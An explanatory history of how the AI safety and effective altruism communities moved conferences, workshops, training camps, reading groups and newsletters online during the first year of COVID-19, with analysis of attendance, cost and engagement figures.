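# The AI safety community in the first year of COVID-19 (2020)

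## How did the AI safety community meet before the pandemic, and what replaced its conferences?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. At the start of 2020 it was young and small. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the field's move towards the mainstream to 2015 and 2016, when OpenAI started, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley. Four years later CHAI had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group, works on how to aim AI systems reliably at known goals. MIRI (2019) told its donors that its research team was about to reach 20 people. In Oxford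 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied AI among other threats to human survival. In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, CHAI's director, Russell (2020), wrote of "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community" and wanted his centre's ideas to spread beyond it.

Many of these people also belonged to one of two wider circles. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good, and reducing the risk from AI is one of its main causes. CHAI's students and staff served at EA conferences as "ambassadors" to attendees interested in AI safety. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers of the discussion site LessWrong, the blog Slate Star Codex and related blogs. On *Apply*, the sign-up form for MIRI's workshops, applicants had to say whether they had come across the rationality community before, with LessWrong and Slate Star Codex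 as the examples.

Newcomers entered the field through personal contact. CHAI invited people to its annual workshop on the recommendation of past participants, so an invitation depended on already knowing someone. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes its workshops as four-day events in a house in Bodega Bay, California, owned by the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning techniques. Participants spent part of the time on those techniques and part on AI risk, including forecasting, where the technical problems lie, and what research might help. MIRI called the programme the best way it knew to turn talented outsiders into researchers, credited it with hires at MIRI and other organisations, and planned ten workshops for 2020, up from eight. AI Safety Camp put newcomers in teams to try research.

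The largest gatherings were the EA Global conferences, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for the whole movement. CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) describes the first one, in 2015, as an experiment in bringing together "a nascent, primarily virtual community". The conferences existed, then, because people who knew each other's writing online seldom met in person. In March 2020 the community had to go back to meeting online.

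### EA Global in March

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had planned an EA Global conference in San Francisco for March 2020. It cancelled the event and, with less than a month's notice, held an online conference on 21 and 22 March. CEA still expected the pandemic to be short, and on the event's web page, *EA Global* (2020), it promised extra places at an in-person London conference in the autumn. CEA's review of the year lists only online conferences.

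The online version had three parts. Anyone could watch the first, a hosted live broadcast of talks from 10:30 am to 2:30 pm Pacific time on both days. CEA chose those hours with several time zones in mind, and one viewer's main request was for breaks between the talks. Speakers also answered written questions in "Ask Me Anything" threads on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Registered attendees could book one-to-one video meetings through Grip, a networking app, and CEA later kept the meeting slots open for another week.

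The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported in its review of the year that 456 people activated a profile in the app. Survey respondents reported an average of 4.4 new connections, compared with 7.2 at EA Global: San Francisco 2019. They rated their likelihood of recommending the event to a friend at 7.8 out of 10, while in-person EA Global conferences normally score 8.2 to 8.5. But 89% said they felt welcome, in line with earlier conferences.

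CEA met about half of its goals for the weekend. It had wanted the average attendee to come away able to contact five or more new people. According to its mid-year update (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020), 37% of attendees reached that number, compared with 80% at the 2019 London conference, where the average was 9.6. London's average was 2.4 connections higher than that of San Francisco, also an in-person conference that year, and San Francisco's was 2.8 higher than the online event's. Since the two in-person conferences differed by nearly as much, some of the online event's shortfall may be ordinary variation between conferences, but probably not all of it, because the March average was well below both.

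### A larger conference in June

EAGx conferences are regional, volunteer-run versions of EA Global with a broader audience. In 2020, EAGx organisers from several countries joined with CEA to run a single online conference, EAGxVirtual, on 13 and 14 June. They made one-to-one meetings its main focus, let people choose their own ticket price from $5 upwards, and expected to admit nearly everyone who was not completely new to EA.

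It was the largest EA conference up to then, with 1,389 attendees from over 60 countries. (CEA's mid-year update lists 1,424 people from 57 countries; 1,389 is the number who were active in the app.) Attendees reported an average of 4.9 new connections, and the rating rose to 8.4, which is typical of in-person conferences. The organisers had hoped for 700 one-to-one meetings and got 2,495, an average of about 3.6 per active user.

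The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says the June event went better than the March one because it had learned how online events differ from live ones, above all that they need more interactive elements. That is plausible, but the organisers also had far longer to prepare, and the audience had changed. For many people in June, this was their first chance to attend any EA event, and someone with no local group may rate an online conference generously because they have no alternative. A CEA staff member reported warm feedback on the format from people who would not normally be able to travel to a conference.

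CEA ran four more online events that year: two introductory ones for university students, a student summit, and a November conference scheduled for Asia-Pacific time zones. The November conference grew out of plans for in-person conferences in Singapore and Australia.

| Event | Attendees | New connections per attendee | Likelihood to recommend (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global: Virtual (March) | 456 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
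| EAGxVirtual (June) | 1,389 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Two introductory events | 867 | no figure | 8.4 |
| EA Student Summit | 759 students, 193 professionals | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| EAGxAsia-Pacific (November) | 526 | no figure yet | no figure yet |

CEA reported 4,252 attendees across the six events, with an average of 4.6 new connections and a rating of 8.2. Its in-person events in 2019 had drawn about 1,555 people, who reported 8.4 connections each. CEA concluded that attendance had doubled and satisfaction had held steady, but connections and hours of engagement per person had fallen significantly.

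The fall in hours is the weakest of these findings, because CEA changed how it counted them. For 2019 it multiplied the number of attendees by the full length of the programme, as if everyone had attended all of it. For the online events it used viewing data from the event platforms to make what it called a conservative estimate. The 2020 total of about 14,500 hours, which excludes the Asia-Pacific conference, comes to just under four hours a person. People surely did spend less time at online conferences than at in-person ones, but the difference between the two methods exaggerates the fall.

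### What the connection figures can bear

CEA estimated the total number of new connections at an event by multiplying the number of attendees by the average number each reported. That gives about 2,000 for March (456 × 4.4) and about 6,800 for June (1,389 × 4.9). The same calculation for whole years gives roughly 13,100 for the in-person events of 2019 and 19,600 for the online events of 2020, which had many more attendees but averaged fewer new connections per person.

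That result is striking for a year of cancelled conferences, but it rests on a good deal of guesswork. The averages come from people who answered a survey, and they are likely to be those who got something out of the event. At the student summit, 759 students registered and 192 people answered. If, for illustration, a quarter of the June attendees answered and the rest made half as many connections each, the June total would drop from 6,800 to about 4,250. CEA also had no results yet from the Asia-Pacific conference, so the whole-year figure for 2020 includes assumed connections for 526 people.

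CEA measured connections by asking attendees roughly how many new people in the community they felt "able to reach out to (e.g. to ask a favour)". This counts a future co-author the same as a stranger who was friendly for twenty minutes on a video call. It also counts two people who meet and like each other twice, once in each person's answer. These errors are presumably similar from one in-person conference to the next, so they don't affect those comparisons much. They matter more when comparing in-person conferences with online ones, if people who meet on a screen judge differently whom they could ask for a favour.

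CEA had some evidence on quality, but it was mixed. The staff member who wrote about the feedback also said that the formats differed little in whether an attendee made at least one important connection, but reported in the same reply that fewer people had made important connections at EAGxVirtual than at the 2019 London event. A member of EA Israel noted from CEA's charts that first-time attendees made fewer connections than returning ones. An event full of first-timers would therefore score lower in any format, so part of the drop between 2019 and 2020 may come from who attended.

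These figures cover effective altruism as a whole, including people whose interest was global poverty or farm animals. CEA did not publish separate results for AI safety, so the figures don't show how many of the 6,800 connections in June were between two people who worked on AI, though some no doubt were. Caroline Jeanmaire, who handled research strategy and partnerships at CHAI, was an ambassador to six fellows at the year's online EAGx conference. One student at the summit had believed that AI policy required a doctorate in machine learning. An ambassador explained that a master's degree was probably the ideal level, and the student began to consider the career seriously. People in the field wanted these conferences to produce conversations like that one, which evidently worked over video.

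By the summer of 2020, CEA had concluded that online events were normally not quite as good as in-person ones but were cheaper and easier to attend, and that it would probably keep both. EA Global now meets in person again, and IvanB announced 2026 conferences in San Francisco, London and on the US East Coast. Online events continue as EA Connect, which took over the EAGxVirtual format and had more than 3,000 registrations for December 2025, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Connect 2025* (2025).

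### CHAI's workshop

The best record of attendance at events on AI safety alone comes from CHAI. Its annual workshop gathers professors, graduate students and other researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On 1 June, CHAI (2020) reported that it had held its first virtual workshop in May, though a later round-up gives June. About 150 people attended the talks, discussion sessions and one-to-one meetings, up from 30 in 2017, 50 in 2018 and 90 in 2019.

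Attendance rose from 90 to 150 in 2020, an increase of about 67%. It had grown by about 67% from 2017 to 2018 and by 80% from 2018 to 2019, so extending the trend would have predicted 150 or a little more even without the pandemic. The online format, which spared people the flight to California, therefore probably doesn't explain the increase.

Later attendance fits the same reading. CHAI (2021) counted over 150 attendees at its next workshop, also online, and CHAI (2022) counted nearly 145 when the workshop was held in person again, at the Asilomar conference grounds on the Californian coast. If the online format had been raising attendance, it should have dropped when people had to travel again, but it hardly did. Four or five data points cannot settle the matter, and attendance partly reflects how many people the organisers chose to invite. The format may have affected who came more than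 how many came. CHAI invited 24 Chinese participants in 2020, and travel from China that spring would have been close to impossible, but CHAI did not say how many of them took part or whether it would have invited them to Berkeley.

A little over half of the 2020 participants told CHAI that the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. These are self-reports, and CHAI gave no comparable figure for the in-person years, but they suggest that an online workshop can influence research.

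### MIRI leaves Berkeley

CEA and CHAI moved their meetings online, and FHI (2020) reported that its whole staff was working from home. MIRI instead moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020, and many of its researchers spent the year there in groups that quarantined, lived and worked together. In its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, up from an earlier best guess of $6.8 million, and attributed most of the increase to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus.

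Many of the researchers reported "surprisingly large benefits" from living somewhere quiet with several colleagues: shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of course. MIRI compared the arrangement to small EA and alignment retreats, where its staff had long found the conversations unusually good, and it began to consider leaving Berkeley permanently. It had been weighing a move out of the Bay Area for several years, partly because of housing costs, and the pandemic made it easier to act on the idea.

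It is unclear how much the arrangement helped the research. The biggest change MIRI attributed to it was the decision to stop concentrating on the research programme it had begun in 2017, which its director, Nate Soares, said had "largely failed". MIRI might well have reached the same decision in its Berkeley office, though living together may have helped the researchers see the failure sooner. Soares had already complained of slower progress than expected in December 2019, before anyone was in quarantine, and the reasons he gave a year later were mostly about pace and the difficulty of the problem.

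The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, is one rough indicator of the whole field's output. It lists fewer technical papers for 2020 than for 2019. Its compilers were surprised, and could not tell whether the cause was the pandemic, papers missing from their list or a shift towards other formats.

MIRI put its workshops for outsiders on hold because of COVID-19, and on the sign-up form it told applicants to expect a message "after the COVID situation dies down". It did not mention the workshops in its end-of-year update. MIRI's own staff saw more of each other in 2020 than ever, but the programme it had called its best route for new people was closed. CEA and CHAI had replaced their events with online versions, but MIRI did not do the same for its workshops. As of 2023, it was not actively planning more of them. The pandemic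 explains why the workshops closed in 2020, but it does not necessarily explain why they stayed closed. They had served to recruit for a research team that MIRI expected to keep growing, and by the end of 2020 some of that team were leaving as MIRI looked for a new direction.

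## How did newcomers train and find collaborators online?

MIRI suspended its workshops for newcomers in 2020, but AI Safety Camp (AISC) went ahead online. Its research teams consist of early-career researchers and people hoping to move into AI safety from other fields. The first three camps, in Gran Canaria, near Prague and in Madrid, each brought 20 to 28 people together for about ten days. In January 2020, AISC was inviting applications for the fourth, AISC4, which was planned for Toronto in early May and would have been the first in North America. Attendance was free, and CEA's Long-Term Future Fund would cover room and board.

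### AI Safety Camp in May 2020

AI Safety Camp moved online and ran by video conference from 1 to 10 May. Its table of past editions lists 36 applicants, 24 participants and 6 teams, down from 69, 28 and 9 in Madrid the year before. The pandemic can't explain the drop in applicants, because applications closed on 19 January, well before the virus stopped travel to Canada. It also doesn't seem to have made more people give up their places, since 24 of the 32 accepted applicants took part (75%), compared with 28 of 40 in Madrid (70%).

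Going online made the camp much cheaper. The organisers had raised money for ten days in Toronto, but they spent only 11,162 USD of their 40,253 USD budget. This came to 465 USD per participant, while the Madrid camp had cost about 750 EUR per participant. They used the unspent 28,852 USD to fund the next camp, which was also online, and had 18,660 USD left afterwards.

Participants rated the camp 3.83 out of 5 on average, down from 4.46 in Madrid. The three in-person camps had scored between 4.46 and 4.76, and no online camp since has scored above 4.16. When the camp moved online, the organisers also began asking how satisfied participants were with it instead of how they felt about it, which may explain some of the drop. Satisfaction probably did fall, because participants also became less likely to recommend the camp to a friend, and Madrid hadn't set a high standard. The organisers thought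 it was probably their least well-organised edition.

The online camp scored 3.39 for socialising, barely above the 3.31 for the in-person camp in Madrid. But Madrid had itself done poorly on this point, scoring 1.69 points below the Prague camp in the organisers' own adjusted comparison.

Two questions added in 2020 are a better guide to whether people found collaborators. Participants rated how likely they were to contact a teammate for help at 4.33 out of 5, and someone from another team at 3.28. They got to know their teammates over video but met the other participants much less. The rating for other teams would presumably be higher at in-person camps, because everyone eats together, but the organisers had not asked the question at those camps.

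### A longer camp and many more applicants

For AISC5, the organisers replaced the ten-day format with work spread over January to May 2021. Average satisfaction rose to 4.16, but only 19 people filled in the form each time, so about six people each giving one point more would account for the gain. Respondents' satisfaction with their own productivity barely changed (3.33, then 3.32). Later online camps kept the longer format.

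| Edition | Format | Applicants | Participants | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Would contact someone from another team (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC3 (2019) | Madrid | 69 | 28 | 4.46 | not asked |
| AISC4 (2020) | online, 10 days | 36 | 24 | 3.83 | 3.28 |
| AISC5 (2021) | online, 4 months | 39 | 22 | 4.16 | 3.00 |
| AISC6 (2022) | online, 5 months | 229 | 45 | 4.16 | 2.74 |
| AISC8 (2023) | online, 5 months | 219 | 65 | 3.88 | 2.50 |
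| AISC9 (2024) | online, 3 months | 240 | 122 | 4.05 | 2.50 |
| AISC10 (2025) | online, 3 months | 418 | 156 | no figure | no figure |

(AISC7 was a small, invitation-only camp near Prague in October 2022, at about 2,000 USD per participant. From AISC8 on, the counts leave out project leads.)

Participants became less willing to contact people from other teams as the camp grew, probably because it is hard to get to know 122 people over video. But their willingness had already slipped at AISC5, even though that camp was slightly smaller than AISC4.

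Applications rose by only three for AISC5, the first AI Safety Camp planned as an online event, which suggests that the cost and trouble of travel had not been keeping many people away. They jumped a year later, for AISC6. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* (Shimi, 2021) advertised research problems that established researchers such as Stuart Armstrong and Beth Barnes would propose and supervise, whereas teams at AISC5 had settled on their own proposals. The work would take an hour on a normal weekday, with longer sprints at weekends. Better-known mentors and hours that fit around a job seem a likelier cause of the jump than the move online, though the online format did let the organisers take far more people without paying for accommodation. The camp has stayed online, with another virtual edition scheduled for January to April 2026.

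### What the teams produced

Three of the four members of one AISC4 team kept working together after the camp and wrote a series of posts on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. AI Safety Camp notes in its list of outputs that the most productive of the three, Adam Shimi, was already working on the topic before he applied, and that the organiser Remmelt Ellen thought he would probably have written about as much without the camp. Another AISC4 team surveyed researchers about the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. It shared the full results with FHI and others but did not publish them widely because it feared bad publicity.

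The best-known result came from AISC5, where a team wanted to clearly demonstrate an AI system that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of each level, then moved the coin to random places. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as capably as before. The work became the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. One of its contributors, Lee Sharkey, belonged to a different team at the same camp, so at least one useful contact formed between teams.

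AI Safety Camp's table of editions lists 12 teams for AISC5, but its write-up describes six. Six is almost certainly right, because the write-up names 23 team members, one of whom, Max Chiswick, was also an organiser, and the other 22 match the number of participants in the table.

### Did the camp change careers?

The camp's organisers later commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research, a small research firm. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, focused on AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, all of them online. Of the 101 participants they traced, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but did so afterwards, not counting the camp project itself. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they counted eight people (7.9% of those traced) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who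 went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

They also sent a survey to participants from every edition. Four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Satisfied alumni are more likely to answer such a survey. If the camp was pivotal for none of the other alumni, the rate among all 249 would be 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

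Even that range depends on a judgement about what each person would have done without the camp. It attracts people who already want to work on AI safety, and some of the eight would surely have found another way in. The assessment had no comparison group of rejected applicants. Arb's directors were also alumni of the camp, as the assessment discloses, though Holton, who did the investigation, had expected to find almost no one whose path had really changed.

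If 5–10% of participants became researchers, AISC4 would have produced one or two. AISC4 and AISC5 together cost about $21,400 for 46 people, or roughly $4,600–9,300 per new researcher. Holton and Yagudin estimated $12,000–30,000 because they used the larger budgets the organisers were by then proposing. They also calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for a year of one person's training. By these figures the online camps were a cheap way to recruit, even if half of the apparent conversions would have happened anyway. Nobody has made the same count for the in-person camps, so it is unknown whether they converted more people.

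### AI Safety Support

The camp took a few dozen people a year and expected a serious commitment from them. Linda Linsefors, who had helped organise the first camp, wanted something easier to join. In August 2019 Linsefors had run a technical AI safety unconference in Blackpool, England, at a hotel for people working on effective altruism projects. Participants at an unconference propose and run the sessions themselves. A second was planned there for May 2020, costing £150 and open only to people with some prior involvement in the field. The pandemic made that impossible, so Linsefors replaced it with Web-TAISU, which ran online from 13 to 17 May, starting three days after AISC4 ended.

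In *Web-TAISU*, Linsefors (2020) explained that the event's format would stay much the same as in 2019, but with shorter days because online calls are tiring and participants lived in many time zones. On the opening evening, people took turns pitching sessions. Anyone interested waved at the camera, and the proposer decided whether there was enough demand to go ahead. Linsefors particularly encouraged sessions on research ideas too unfinished for a blog post. Participants could pay whatever they liked, including nothing, but Linsefors warned that the events would probably stop without a decent salary.

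*AI Safety Discussion Days* (Linsefors, 2020) announced a roughly monthly series of online discussions. The first was on 7 June, with an open schedule that ran from midnight to midnight UTC, and anyone could listen in. Linsefors mainly worried that conversations would drop to the level of the least informed person present and drive away the experienced researchers whom beginners had come to hear.

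By then the project was called AI Safety Support. It launched its web page in May, held its first Discussion Day in June and incorporated as an association in Australia in October (AI Safety Support, 2020). Linsefors's partner in the project was JJ Hepburn, one of the organisers of AISC4. They wanted to help early-career researchers and people changing careers meet others in the field and find out whether the work suited them.

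The Discussion Days soon became shorter and more structured. A typical one in the autumn lasted three and a half hours, with a talk and questions, then one-to-one conversations between randomly paired participants, then small groups on topics participants had suggested. They were held on the second Monday of the month for Europe, Africa and the Americas, and on the fourth Monday for Asia-Pacific, Europe and Africa. The programme in *Discussion Days* includes both established researchers, such as David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy, and newcomers. In November, two members of an AISC4 team presented their work on extracting human preferences from trained agents and asked for advice on continuing it.

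AI Safety Support kept a shared calendar of online events, including events run by others, and helped grow a Slack group that Andrei Alexandru had started. Members used the group to find study partners and compare graduate school applications. A mentorship scheme opened for sign-ups in November, with the first pairs due to start in January 2021. Third-year doctoral students could be mentors because they already counted as senior in such a new field.

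AI Safety Support's *Past events* quotes grateful participants but gives no attendance figures, so it is hard to say how many people all this reached. One participant wrote that Web-TAISU had shown them the gaps in their knowledge and introduced them to possible collaborators, but that its value would depend on whether any collaboration happened. The same list includes the Blackpool unconference and two training workshops from 2019, and describes the ideals behind the organisation as older than its name. So Linsefors already had the idea of helping newcomers before the pandemic moved the work online, where a small team could serve several continents.

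Money was short from the start. By November 2020 both founders were spending most of their working time on the project and relying on donations, and one fairly large donation was late. Larger grants followed. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists grants received by July 2022 of $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds. In July 2023, Hepburn announced that the organisation was closing indefinitely.

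Hepburn gave burnout and lack of money as the reasons. The organisation had run out of funds while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. Hepburn learned only after the announcement that the fund was also low on money. A private donor who could have paid for a whole year had hesitated, assuming the fund's silence meant it had doubts about the project. The Australian charity behind AI Safety Support continued to host other projects. The pandemic had little to do with this, as small organisations that depend on one grant after another often end this way.

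### Fellowships and reading groups

Attendance fell at local effective altruism groups, some of which ran their own AI safety programmes. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) estimated that about 12,300 people came to at least one group event in 2020, down from about 14,500 in 2019, and thought COVID-19 was the reason. CEA counted about 250 active groups in 2020, up from 176 the year before, so the average fell more steeply, from about 82 people per group to about 49, though some of the additional groups were probably new and small. At the universities CEA was focusing on, attendance rose from about 2,000 to 2,500.

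Fellowships did better than ordinary events. In effective altruism, a fellowship is a reading and discussion course that lasts about eight weeks and requires an application. It works about as well over video as in person. CEA counted 184 people in summer fellowships in 2020 and expected about 430 more in the autumn. More than 85 of the summer fellows, nearly half, already organised groups and so were hardly newcomers. CEA had also rewritten the curriculum and trained discussion leaders, and either change could have raised the numbers without a pandemic. The courses covered effective altruism in general, with AI as one of several topics.

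The best-documented AI safety reading group had been online for years before the pandemic. Søren Elverlin was already hosting the weekly *AI Safety reading group* in early 2017, with meeting times given in UTC. By 2019 it was meeting on Skype every Wednesday. Elverlin summarised an article and the group discussed it, sometimes with the author. Guests had included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Eric Drexler. In January 2020, two months before the lockdowns in Europe and America, Elverlin's *Q&A with Stuart Russell in AISafety.com Reading Group* invited people to question Russell about his book *Human Compatible*.

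Before COVID-19, someone with no AI safety researchers nearby could already talk to leading ones every week through the online AISafety.com Reading Group. The pandemic doesn't seem to have made the group busier, since by July 2021 it was meeting every two weeks. It later returned to a weekly schedule, and in 2025 it reached session 327, still online.

According to EA Cambridge, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, in November 2020 was a local reading group. Newcomers couldn't follow the papers and stopped coming, while the experts learned little from the discussion. Richard Ngo, a researcher, then offered to put together a curriculum that would take beginners through the subject in order. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tested it in two cohorts of five between January and March 2021.

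EA Cambridge opened the second round of the course to everyone that May, following the model of the EA fellowships. The organiser expected about 50 applications and received about 260. The course accepted 168 participants, most of them outside Britain. They met online for seven weeks in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. The course later became AI Safety Fundamentals. Some of the people who worked on it had met at AI Safety Camp.

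EA Cambridge suggested that lockdowns might partly explain the demand, since people stuck at home were looking for things to do online. Lockdowns may have increased it in 2021, but AI Safety Camp, which recruited similar people, still had more than 200 applicants in both 2023 and 2024, after lockdowns had ended.

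## Did the Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter grow because of the pandemic?

The Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter were both growing quickly before COVID-19, and there are no figures from around March 2020 that would show a jump. Both deal with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and much of the discussion among researchers had taken place there since 2018. One would expect lockdowns to have sent more people to both, because researchers who could no longer meet could still read each other's work online.

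### The Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018, after two months of open testing. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. The team thought a website would serve a young field better than a journal or a conference, because posts appear at once and readers can respond quickly. So the forum carried on as before when conferences stopped.

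The forum was open to all readers, but only members could post on it directly. The LessWrong team's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) puts the membership at about 50 to 100 researchers at organisations such as MIRI, CHAI, FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and their collaborators. Whatever members wrote also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where outsiders could comment. Members could also promote a LessWrong post to the forum, and its author could then answer comments there. Newcomers got in this way during 2020, since the forum didn't take direct submissions from non-members until August 2021. The AI Safety Camp team that studied goal-directedness published its posts on the forum.

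The LessWrong team had given the same range, 50 to 100 members, at the launch in 2018, and wanted the group to grow slowly. A surge of interest in 2020 would therefore hardly have affected membership. It might have affected the number of posts and comments, but there is no consistent count of either for 2019, 2020 and 2021. By August 2021 the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. That is roughly 60 posts a month since the launch, but the average doesn't show whether the rate changed over that period.

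*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest thing to a yearly series. It collected 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, and found that output rose from under 20 items a year in 2017 to over 400 by 2022. It gives the yearly counts only as a graph, which shows forum posts still rising strongly after 2019. That rise includes the pandemic period but began before it, and a website that opened in late 2018 was bound to grow from almost nothing.

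Their data also help explain the fall in technical papers in 2020 that an earlier catalogue of safety research had found. Kirchner and colleagues at first saw a steep drop in papers after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, as if researchers had switched from papers to posts. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. Once they included the papers it found, the number of papers rose about as fast as the number of posts. The program added 4,621 papers to the original 707, so it probably included some that aren't alignment research. Still, missing papers now seem a better explanation for the drop than the pandemic.

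### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter to one test recipient in April 2018. It became a weekly email that summarised new papers and posts and added an opinion on many of them. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019), Shah listed its sources: other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for sifting new preprints. Shah often aimed to make a summary more useful than the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. Shah called the opinions "probably the key feature", because authors tend to think their own ideas important, and a researcher who did not do the work can put the results in context. Each issue took Shah about 15 hours. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, which researchers could search when they found an unfamiliar paper.

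Producing the Alignment Newsletter was soon too much for one person, and in the summer of 2019 issues came out only every two weeks. By September there were eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and someone else had taken over the publishing, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). With the extra help, the newsletter became weekly again. Its team had therefore grown before the pandemic began.

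| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who open an issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who click a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

Subscriptions grew by about 66% a year over these two years. Growth then slowed to about 6% over the next year, reaching just over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022 (EA Forum wiki, *Alignment Newsletter*).

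It is unclear whether the pandemic sped up the newsletter's growth, because no subscriber count from March 2020 is known and the two years of fast growth include eleven months before the lockdowns. The increase of 1,554 subscribers is about 15 a week. The newsletter had gained about 17 a week in its first year, so steady growth at that rate would account for nearly all of the later growth. The figures are equally consistent with slow sign-ups in 2019 and faster ones in 2020. The slowdown after April 2021 may have come from people going out again, but it may also have come from a gap in publication, since Shah sent out no issues for a few months before July 2022.

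In a 2021 review of the newsletter's first three years, Shah didn't credit the pandemic for its growth. Shah called the growth organic, with no push for publicity, and wrote that "not that much has changed". Publicity had mattered more in the first year. The newsletter gained 112 subscribers in one week of July 2018 after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about it. It gained another 29 the following week, which Shah attributed to a Slate Star Codex post and to LessWrong featuring an issue.

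At the start of the pandemic, Shah noticed that the share of subscribers who opened an issue kept jumping between less than 20% and more than 40%, and was never in between. Shah had no idea why. A fault in how the email service counted opens seems likelier to me than a change in readers' habits, because disruption to their lives would probably not produce such a sharp split.

The subscriber count is also a poor measure of the AI safety community. Shah estimated in 2019 that researchers in the field would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers, even if most of them had signed up. Of 25 subscribers picked at random, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and Shah could not easily identify five others. If sign-ups did speed up in 2020, many of the new readers may have had no plan to work on AI safety.

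Opens per issue doubled between 2019 and 2021, but clicks hardly changed. Shah suggested that readers had less need to follow the links because the summaries had become fuller. Early summaries often stated a problem and a result so that readers could decide whether to read the paper. Later ones more often explained the key ideas, and Shah sometimes devoted a whole issue to one topic, such as a long report on when transformative AI might arrive.

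Longer explanations left room for fewer papers. Shah increasingly chose work that fitted a particular view of alignment, and warned that other researchers would choose quite different papers. This made the newsletter a worse overview of the field, though Shah still thought it was a pretty good one. Shah attributed the change to having developed settled views soon after the 2019 review, so the pandemic doesn't seem to have caused it. By April 2021, more than half of the nine other contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again writing most of the content.

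The newsletter stopped in July 2022. Shah opened issue 172 by apologizing for a long hiatus, having been busy and also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. Shah planned to continue without promising a weekly issue, but the archive (Shah 2018, *Alignment Newsletter*) ends with issue 173, which came out as a podcast on 21 July.

### The EA Forum and LessWrong

The EA Forum has better figures for 2020, though it covers all of effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that pageviews rose by 90% that year and monthly active users by 30%. Some of this traffic came from the pandemic. Three of that year's ten most viewed posts were about the coronavirus or vaccine development, with about 19,900 views between them. One user told CEA that the forum's importance had become clearer as "social isolation" set in.

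CEA had also been working to bring in readers. It improved the forum's poor search ranking, though it later decided the gains hadn't been worth the effort. More people arrived through social media early in the year, until CEA failed to keep up its posting. The forum also got a better text editor, topic tags, and a front page that gave more weight to highly rated posts. At two of the online conferences that replaced in-person events because of the pandemic, a CEA staff member gave talks encouraging people to write, and CEA estimated that at least a dozen published their first post as a result.

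Growth on the EA Forum didn't slow after the first lockdowns. *EA Forum engagement doubled in the last year* (West, 2021) reports 727 logged-in visitors in October 2019, 1,140 in October 2020 and 1,954 in October 2021, increases of 57% and 71%. The 57% increase is well above CEA's 30%, probably because the two figures cover different periods or count users differently. The forum was also growing before the pandemic. Among EA Survey respondents, 20% were forum members in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 38% in 2020.

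When asked whether COVID-19 explained the growth, West replied that the pandemic had probably led people to spend more time online, but that effective altruism was also growing quickly. West added that the EA Forum had doubled over the past year, while LessWrong and the careers site 80,000 Hours had not grown very much. If the pandemic had been the main cause, all three should have benefited. However, that comparison starts in October 2020, so it can't rule out a jump on LessWrong in spring 2020. LessWrong's users also wrote about the virus, but no available figures show how many new readers this brought to the site or to AI safety.

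### What the pandemic suggested about AI risk

The pandemic gave the community something new to argue about, though it took up little of the newsletter. In Shah's archive, only the title of issue 104, from June 2020, mentions COVID. That issue covered *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020), a post by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind.

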